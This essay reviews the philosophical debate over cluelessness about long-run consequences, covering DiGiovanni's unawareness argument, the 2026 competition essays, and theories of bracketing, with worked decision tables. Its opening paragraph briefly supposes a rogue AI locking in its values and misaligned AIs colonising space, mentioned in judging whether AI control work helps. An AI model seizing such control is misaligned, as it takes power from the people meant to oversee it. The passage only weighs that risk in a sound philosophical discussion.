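Examples like these aren't enough to establish cluelessness, since almost any action might backfire. The argument needs the stronger claim that some reasonable distributions give the bad effects more weight than the good ones. DiGiovanni tries to show this for AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from causing harm even if they have goals we don't want. His estimates of how much the work changes the chance that a rogue AI locks in its values range from −2 to +1 percentage points. It might raise the chance by making AI companies complacent. With similar ranges for other outcomes, the work is good overall on some estimates and bad on others. But this result follows largely from the ranges he chose, and someone who thinks control work clearly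 lowers the risk of lock-in would reject the estimates on which it raises that risk.

DiGiovanni also doubts that we know the value of the events themselves. Using a distinction he credits to Anni Leskelä, he asks both whether achieving an aim would be good overall and whether a given project would achieve it without doing greater harm elsewhere. He finds it unclear whether humans colonising space would be better than misaligned AIs doing so, because each covers so many different futures. This doubt goes further than the reply by Kollin and colleagues, which works even if we know which lock-in events are good. It is also harder to accept. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler's entry in the 2026 competition, a character imagines a button that is certain to make humanity vanish instantly. She thinks such cases show that the most radical readings of DiGiovanni's thesis are implausible.

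### Can we count the unknown effects as zero?

If we have no idea whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance, perhaps we should expect them to cancel out. Soares reasons this way about surprises when he has no reason to think they will make an event more likely rather than less. MacAskill says something similar, but about effects such as changing which children are born, and Greaves also accepts the reasoning for effects of that kind.

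DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of an effect is different from having equal reason to expect either direction. On this view, discovering a new possibility breaks the symmetry because it should change what we expect of those we still haven't discovered. But a symmetry can hold now even if future evidence would break it. Five heads in a row might convince you that a coin is biased, but this doesn't make it wrong to start at 50%. The reply therefore has to rest on discoveries we have already made. Robi Rahman, a commenter, objected that if we can tell from those discoveries which way our estimates are biased, we should correct the estimates and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in several directions and that nobody knows how to weigh them. The dispute is therefore over whether the unknown effects are symmetrical, as in Greaves's example of the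 old lady, or asymmetrical, as in her example of the malaria charity.

Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because we never know all the consequences of ordinary decisions either, yet precise estimates and intuition often serve us well. DiGiovanni replies that unawareness comes in degrees. Two actions become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and ordinary decisions rarely depend on such choices because we understand the mechanisms better. But people who tried to improve the whole future have often found a consideration that reversed their view. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force without considering the benefits of science.

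The success of short-term forecasters, which Lewis relies on, might still suggest that our guesses about the long run are slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni counts this as weak evidence in their favour, but thinks it is unclear how to weigh it against the biases in which possibilities occur to us and the results of explicit models, which have to cover an extremely complex set of consequences. This position is coherent, but it depends on a judgement that neither side of the debate has a good way to test. DiGiovanni acknowledges that disagreements about the third premise partly reflect different intuitions about how to extrapolate from past surprises.

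Which premise you reject affects what you should do. Someone who thinks an impartial justification can leave out the effects we are clueless about will arguably favour neartermist causes. Someone who accepts best guesses about total consequences should look for the projects that do best after counting as many strange considerations as possible, which may or may not be the usual longtermist ones. Someone else might accept the first two premises but think that saving resources until we know more is clearly better than the alternatives. DiGiovanni doubts that saving works, because handing resources or decisions to our successors also has large effects we can't foresee.

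### The 2026 competition

The Cluelessness Critiques Competition drew 76 essays in August 2026 (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The three judges saw promise in the winning essays, but none had significantly changed their minds. They chose not to award a further prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional solution or critique, which remains open. This is only modest evidence for the argument, because one judge, DiGiovanni, had written it and the other two, Clifton and Mogensen, had defended related views.

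Elliott Thornley won first place with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Suppose you are so clueless about a proposition that your probability for it, *p*, ranges from below 0.01 to above 0.99, and you have these options:

| Option | Lives saved if true | Lives saved if false | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on true | 100 | 0 | 100*p* |
| Bet on false | 0 | 100 | 100(1 − *p*) |
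| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each bet is worse than the sure thing on some distribution, so DiGiovanni's first premise implies that you can't justifiably prefer either bet to it. But the sure thing is never the best option, because on every distribution at least one of the bets saves 50 or more lives in expectation. Thornley thinks it is wrong to choose the sure thing and concludes that the premise is false.

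The second challenge doesn't depend on that intuition. Flipping a fair coin to decide which bet to take saves 50 lives in expectation whatever *p* is, which beats the sure thing on every distribution. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an action isn't best on any distribution, some lottery over the available actions is better than it on all of them. So if real life contains such actions, we are justified in preferring something to them, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong. His third premise is false if it is meant to cover lotteries, and otherwise his conclusion doesn't follow.

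Thornley thinks real examples are easy to find. Giving exactly $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is one, since it is hard to see how reflection could convince you that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. One reader pointed out that if a cent makes no difference on some distribution, the three donations tie, and $5 could still be among the best options. Thornley advises choosing an action that is uniquely best on at least one distribution in your representor. You could find one by maximising expected value with the probabilities you would give if forced to. This comes close to the ordinary practice that the argument from unawareness was supposed to undermine.

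Clifton calls this "a really neat argument", but he thinks being best on one distribution is very weak support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution and terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. He wouldn't let such weak support override other plausible moral views. In his comments on the essay, he also doubts that we can tell which actions pass Thornley's test. We have so many possible actions that an argument like the one about $5 might count against any of them. Thornley answered that extreme actions, such as giving away all your money, are easier to identify, because you can't give more.

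Clifton's last doubt is about the lottery itself. You prefer the coin flip to the sure thing, but once the coin has landed you will hold one of the two bets, and you won't prefer either bet to the sure thing. He would like a rule that avoids this inconsistency but doesn't have one. With 50 expected lives against one, it is hard to believe that the coin flip isn't better, so his worry about thin support is the more persuasive reply. Thornley's refutation of the conclusion survives that worry, which is only about how much guidance the refutation gives us.

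Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place with a defence of bracketing, argues against maximality. It seems wrong that a single probability distribution on which the other action does better can turn a clear preference into complete indeterminacy, so Vinding proposes that preferences come in degrees. One possible measure is the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected value, divided by half the combined width of the ranges.

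In the corrected donation case, the malaria donation ranges from −60 to 30, with a midpoint of −15, and the wish donation is always worth 6. The measure is −21/45, or about −0.47, a moderate preference for the wish donation. But if the highest chance of depletion were 50% instead of 80%, the malaria donation would range from −15 to 30, and the measure would be about +0.07, a slight preference for the malaria donation. This illustrates Clifton's main concern that the boundaries of our real representors are "hopelessly fuzzy", so we often couldn't say even to what degree one action is better. In a separate comment, Mogensen was unsure what a graded answer means when the question is whether to prefer one action to another.

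Clifton also objects that adding the same background consequences to both actions can reverse the verdict. Vinding's reply included an example with four distributions:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| *B* | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *A* with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| *B* with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

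*A* has the higher midpoint without the background and *B* has the higher midpoint with it, although the difference between them on each distribution is the same. Vinding suggests that this may be acceptable, since the background affects what we should expect of the two total outcomes differently. Clifton considers it a serious flaw in anything meant to track which action has better consequences. If he developed the idea, he would use the midpoint of the differences between the actions, which the background can't affect. That rule can rank three actions in a cycle, but he isn't sure that degrees of preference have to avoid cycles.

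## Bracketing: choosing by the effects one can compare

An impartial altruist who can't compare the total consequences of two actions might still choose by the consequences they can compare. In *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness*, Clifton approaches this idea by treating a decision as a sum of reasons for and against an action, each with its own weight. For an ideal Bayesian, this means calculating expected total welfare. Real people can't do that calculation, so they need another account of how much weight their reasons deserve.

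To choose between the malaria charity and the wish charity, Clifton sorts his reasons into two sets. He knows how to weigh the direct effects, which favour the malaria charity. He has no idea how to weigh the long-run effects, such as those of a larger population. He could force himself to make a best guess about them, or represent them by a wide range of values, in which case maximality permits either donation. His third option is to give the whole set of long-run reasons a net weight of zero and donate to the malaria charity.

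Giving the set zero weight is different from believing that the long-run effects cancel out. If they cancelled exactly, one new reason to expect good long-run effects from the wish charity would tip the balance. Clifton would often still give the set zero weight after learning of such a reason, because he wouldn't know how to weigh it against the others. He isn't fully convinced by the proposal, and admits that there is no sharp line between reasons we can weigh and those we can't.

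DiGiovanni was sympathetic to this approach but pointed out that we can divide up an action's effects in many ways. You could say you are confident that the malaria donation saves lives and clueless about the rest of its effects. You could also say you are confident that it makes one particular flourishing future less likely, by slightly raising the risk of extinction, and clueless about the rest. These two divisions lead to opposite choices, so a theory of bracketing has to specify in advance which units to divide effects into.

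### Two versions of bracketing

Kollin and colleagues use beneficiaries as their units, which could be persons, short episodes in a person's life, or regions of space and time. The general term for these units is "locations of value". The theory has two versions.

In bottom-up bracketing, you compare the two actions for each beneficiary separately and set aside everyone for whom the actions are incomparable. Then you add up the effects on those who remain and prefer the action that is better for them in total.

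Top-down bracketing starts with the groups of beneficiaries whose total welfare you can compare under two actions. You then keep only the maximal groups, those to which you can't add any more beneficiaries without becoming clueless. One action ranks above the other if it is at least as good for every maximal group and better for at least one.

In the corrected donation case, the malaria donation's chance of depleting resources ranges from 20% to 80%. The two donations are incomparable for future people, so bottom-up bracketing sets future people aside and favors the malaria donation, which is better by 9 units for the two children. Top-down bracketing gives the same answer. Adding future people to any group makes the donations incomparable for that group, so the two children form the only maximal group.

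On Kollin and colleagues' original figures, neither version of bracketing would select the malaria charity. The wish charity is never worse for future people on those figures, so bottom-up bracketing must count them, and the total is incomparable. Under top-down bracketing, two maximal groups give conflicting results: the two children, and the ill child together with future people. Bracketing therefore depends heavily on having doubts in both directions. If you thought a donation could harm the future but not help it, effects on the future would count again.

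Sometimes neither version gives an answer even when the numbers are right. Suppose *A* benefits one person by 1 unit if some event happens, *B* benefits another person by 1 unit if it doesn't, and the event's probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Then *A* is better for the first person and *B* is better for the second, but the total benefits of *A* and *B* are incomparable.

### Why the authors prefer top-down bracketing

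Bottom-up bracketing can choose an action that is certain to produce less total welfare. In the following case, the probability of the event again ranges from 0 to 1:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| *A*, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| *B*, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| *B*, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

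If *p* is the probability of the event, person 2 can expect 10*p* from *A* and 20(1 − *p*) from *B*, so *A* is better for them only if *p* is above 2/3. *A* is better for person 3 only if *p* is below 1/3. Under bottom-up bracketing, we set both of them aside, which leaves person 1, who gains 1 unit from *A*. We therefore choose *A*, with a guaranteed total of 11, over *B*, with a guaranteed total of 20. Under top-down bracketing, we choose *B*, because we can compare the actions for the three people as a group.

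Kollin and colleagues argue that using the bottom-up version only when total consequences are incomparable doesn't solve the underlying problem. Suppose a fourth person's welfare is so uncertain that the total becomes incomparable. The restricted rule would then choose *A* again, although *B* is still clearly better for persons 2 and 3 together.

Top-down bracketing also has an odd feature. If we add a second person just like person 1 and split the four people into two pairs, one containing person 2 and the other person 3, the rule prefers *A* for each pair considered separately but *B* for all four. The authors accept this because persons 2 and 3 provide a strong reason for *B* only when we consider them together.

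### Cycles

Both versions can rank three actions in a circle. Suppose that person 1 gets 2 units from *A*, 1 from *B* and nothing from *C*, whatever happens. Person 2 gets 2, 20 and 10 units respectively if an event happens, and 10, 2 and 20 if it doesn't. With the probability of the event again anywhere from 0 to 1, the differences in expected welfare are as follows:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Both | Ranking |
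|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* minus *B* | 1 | −18 to 8 | −17 to 9 | *A* above *B* |
| *B* minus *C* | 1 | −18 to 10 | −17 to 11 | *B* above *C* |
| *C* minus *A* | −2 | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 | *C* above *A* |

The first two comparisons leave out person 2, but the third includes both people, and this is what produces the circle.

Some philosophers think that "better than" can't run in a circle because of what the words mean. Kollin and colleagues answer that their ranking can be about which action to choose, not about which is better. But if every action ranks below another, maximality permits none of them. Kollin and colleagues therefore use a more permissive rule, which forbids an action only if some alternative ranks above it and also above everything that it ranks above. *C* ranks above *A* but not above *B*, which *A* ranks above, so *C* doesn't rule out *A*. By the same reasoning, *B* and *C*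 are permissible too. If we add a version of *A* that is slightly worse for everyone, the rule forbids it, because *A* ranks above it and above everything that it ranks above.

A series of choices is more troublesome. Suppose you have *A*, and someone offers to swap it for the slightly worse version. If you refuse, you can swap *A* for *B*, and if you refuse that, you can swap it for *C*. Reasoning backwards, you would take *C* at the last step, so your choice at the second step is between *B* and *C*, and you would take *B*. Your choice at the first step is then between *B* and the worse version of *A*. Under bracketing you prefer the worse *A*, so you end up with it even though you could have kept *A* by refusing every swap.

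The proposed solution is to limit which plans bracketing may choose from. You first discard any plan that the ordinary comparison of total consequences would at some point give you a reason to abandon. This rules out keeping *A* to the end, because *C* has the better total and is available at the last step. It also rules out taking the worse *A*, for the same reason. This leaves *B* and *C*, and bracketing chooses *B*.

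This works, but only because of the filter, which would protect almost any ranking from giving up value for nothing. The filter also means choosing *B* over the worse *A* at the first step, although bracketing ranks the worse *A* above *B* when they are the only two options. The authors accept this because they want total consequences to take priority wherever we can compare them.

They are less satisfied with how the rule handles learning. It chooses a plan at the outset, using the groups for which you can compare the actions' effects at that point. It may therefore not recommend research that would let you compare two actions for people you currently have to set aside, even if that research is well worth doing. One commenter worried that people who bracket would never learn about the problems they set aside, and would lose influence to people willing to make provisional guesses. Clifton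 says he and his co-authors don't yet have much of an answer.

### Persons or places

Clifton is more worried about which locations of value to use. Persons seem the natural choice, but almost anything we do changes who will be born. If never existing counts as zero welfare, *A* is better for all the happy people who would exist only if we chose *A*, and *B* is better for all those who would exist only if we chose *B*. There will then be maximal groups favouring each option, so top-down bracketing will give no verdict.

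Regions of space and time avoid this problem. A region of the Earth in the far future might contain one happy person if we choose *A* and a different one if we choose *B*. If we can't say which is more likely, the actions are incomparable for that region and we can set it aside. But regions don't seem to matter morally, whereas the people in them do. Still, using people as the units may give no guidance, and Clifton is open to the idea that regions are the best we can do.

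An essay published under the name Impartial Partially, which shared second place in the 2026 competition, argues for bracketing by person and defends the bottom-up version. It argues that *A* is the right choice in the case with totals of 11 and 20. Given our beliefs, person 1 would object if we chose *B*, while persons 2 and 3 would not object to either action. On this view, if our reasons to help come from individuals, we should ask which action, if either, gives each individual better prospects before adding anything up.

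The essay supports this with an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which an infinite line of people has one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. Each person then becomes 100 units better off. There is still one person at every level, so nothing has improved if we look only at the pattern of welfare, even though everyone is much better off. This is a good argument against ignoring who gets what. It lends less support to choosing *A* in the three-person case, where we know that persons 2 and 3 together will get 10 units from *A* or 20 from *B*.

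Mogensen illustrates that problem in a comment in the results that Aldred and Tremlett published. He calls whichever person would get 20 units under *B* "Twiggy". Twiggy is certain to get nothing under *A*. If we describe the people this way, Twiggy loses 20 units from *A*, the other uncertain person gains 10 and person 1 gains 1, so bottom-up bracketing favors *B* after all. The verdict depends on how we describe people, and Mogensen concludes that such principles may deepen our uncertainty.

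Clifton found the essay "very well-argued and compelling" but asked about people who don't exist yet. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if we choose *A* and won't exist if we choose *B*. If never existing counts as zero welfare, *A* is better for her and we have to count her. We would also have to count everyone who might live in a utopia if humanity survives. Since we are clueless about which action makes survival more likely, we would again be unable to compare the total effects of *A* and *B*. We could instead match Alice with a counterpart who exists if we choose *B*, which might let us set her aside, but that fits badly with a view based on concern for particular people.

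The author replied that a theory shouldn't give a verdict where there isn't one. If choosing *A* saves one person from malaria but might bring someone into existence who suffers terribly, perhaps either choice is permissible. DiGiovanni agreed that this wouldn't count against the theory, but noted that the author had promised to preserve guidance, and the author conceded that this claim needed to be more precise. In his comments as a judge, DiGiovanni wrote that the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version. He finds moments in a person's life even more plausible units than whole persons. But which moments will exist in the far future also depends on what we do, and he doubts that the best-motivated forms of bracketing will tell us how to act.

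### Does bracketing just ignore cluelessness?

One commenter objected that bracketing solves the problem "by ignoring that it exists", and suggested looking for actions with predictable total effects. Clifton answered that bracketing is meant for situations where no such actions exist. He feels strongly that cluelessness about the far future shouldn't override our reason to help people now, though he isn't certain he will still think so on reflection.

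Brian Hedden makes the complaint more precisely, against a principle that bottom-up bracketing satisfies. He argues that if two actions are incomparable for one person, the reasons on either side haven't cancelled out. A small benefit to someone else doesn't have to settle the matter, because "there was no tie to be broken". Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a particular view of how reasons add up. On the bottom-up view, a person for whom the actions are incomparable gives us no reason either way. This fairly answers the charge of inconsistency, but their positive case still rests mostly on the intuition that we should choose the malaria charity.

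DiGiovanni argues that bracketing is still impartial, because it sets people aside only when we can't tell which action is better for them, however near or far away they are. But he gives its verdicts less weight than ordinary ones. In his view, a benefit to one group is a stronger reason to act when we expect the actions to be equally good for everyone else than when we are clueless about which is better for them.

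Toby Crisford, another commenter, gave a case where the intuition behind bracketing seems to count against the theory. An action gets you a snack but leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a hundred years. It also raises or lowers the chance of a dictatorship lasting thousands of years, and you have no idea which. Since the dictatorship could affect the injured person far more than the glass would, you can't compare how good the action and its alternative are for that person overall. If the same is true of everyone else alive by then, you are the only person left to consider, and under both versions of bracketing you should take the snack.

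Impartial Partially replied that we have other moral reasons not to leave dangerous glass lying around. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the injury should drop out when we consider consequences alone. Clifton's original proposal could do better with this case. It weighs reasons directly, so it could keep the injury while setting the dictatorship aside. Clifton says the proposal was meant to cover more cases than the formal theory, but that nobody has properly worked it out. The proposal would also bring back the problem of how to divide up the effects.

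### Near-term work and animal welfare

We are usually more clueless about the distant future than about the next few years, so Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours neartermism. Bracketing could also explain why many longtermists ignore exotic possibilities, such as effects on parts of the universe that we can't physically reach. Clifton notes that longtermists who bracket those out would need to explain why they don't bracket out the rest of the far future too.

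The case against work on AI risk needs an extra step because, as a commenter pointed out, an AI catastrophe might soon kill the people whom bednets protect. Setting aside the far future would then not set aside the risk. DiGiovanni replied that we would still need a project we expect to lower the risk, and he doubts we know of one. Even if we did, he thinks it would be hard to show that it did more good in the near term than the best work on animal welfare, though he is less confident of that.

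Clifton leans towards animal welfare himself. In a comment written as he was leaving the Center on Long-Term Risk, he put some weight on the view that reasons we can't weigh should count for zero on net. He found this view hard to make theoretically satisfying, but thought it captured his intuitions better than the alternatives did. Following it probably means focusing on near-term consequences, and he thought animal welfare work was best for those. He added that moral views that don't judge actions only by their consequences might also favour fighting the worst ongoing atrocities.

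Even with bracketing, we have to consider unintended effects. Saving people from malaria may mean that more people eat meat, which affects farmed animals. Persuading people to eat less meat spares farmed animals but might also return farmland to the wild, which could be bad for wild animals if their lives contain more suffering than happiness. We might then find one maximal group built around the farmed animals and another built around the wild ones, favouring opposite choices. Clifton offers this only as an illustration. Someone who is clueless about whether wild animals' lives are good or bad might set aside the effects on them, which would leave a reason to promote eating less meat.

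In *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we could be clueless about even the near-term impact of many animal welfare projects. So bracketing supports animal welfare work only if we can find particular projects whose near-term effects we can compare, and the short time horizon doesn't guarantee that we will.

### Bracketing moral theories

DiGiovanni has also applied bracketing to uncertainty about which moral theory is right. A common approach is to score each action under every theory you take seriously, then average the scores according to how much weight you give each theory. But the average can be indeterminate if even one theory leaves you clueless about which action is better. Suppose you give 10% of the weight to common-sense morality, on which kicking a puppy is 1 point worse than not kicking it. The other 90% goes to an impartial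 theory on which the difference could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, because of unforeseeable effects on the far future. The average difference then ranges from about −900 to 900, so you can't say that kicking the puppy is wrong.

DiGiovanni's solution is to find the largest groups of theories that together give a verdict. Here that means setting aside the impartial theory and following common-sense morality. The remaining theories keep their scores, so the method can still account for how much is at stake under each one, at least when there are only two options.

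Theories are a more natural unit here than persons or regions, since we are asking what each theory recommends. But it isn't always clear how to count them. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an engineer who discovers a dangerous design flaw can leak it to the press or report it internally. Both actions are permissible if she thinks of herself as divided between two moral views, but only one is permissible if she splits each view in two.

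DiGiovanni thinks the method plausibly supports neartermism, because one of the views he gives weight to is bracketing over consequences. A longtermist could answer that views with precise beliefs about the far future should dominate, since far more is at stake on them. He replies that the estimates of the stakes on the two kinds of view rest on reasons of different quality, so we can't compare them directly. This leaves a lot to judgement, and someone who finds precise beliefs more compelling than he does could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. He also thinks the answer may depend on the decision. Near-term considerations might settle which career to choose, but if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needed strategic advice, he would give the advice that longtermist views recommend, because helping would sacrifice little in the near term.
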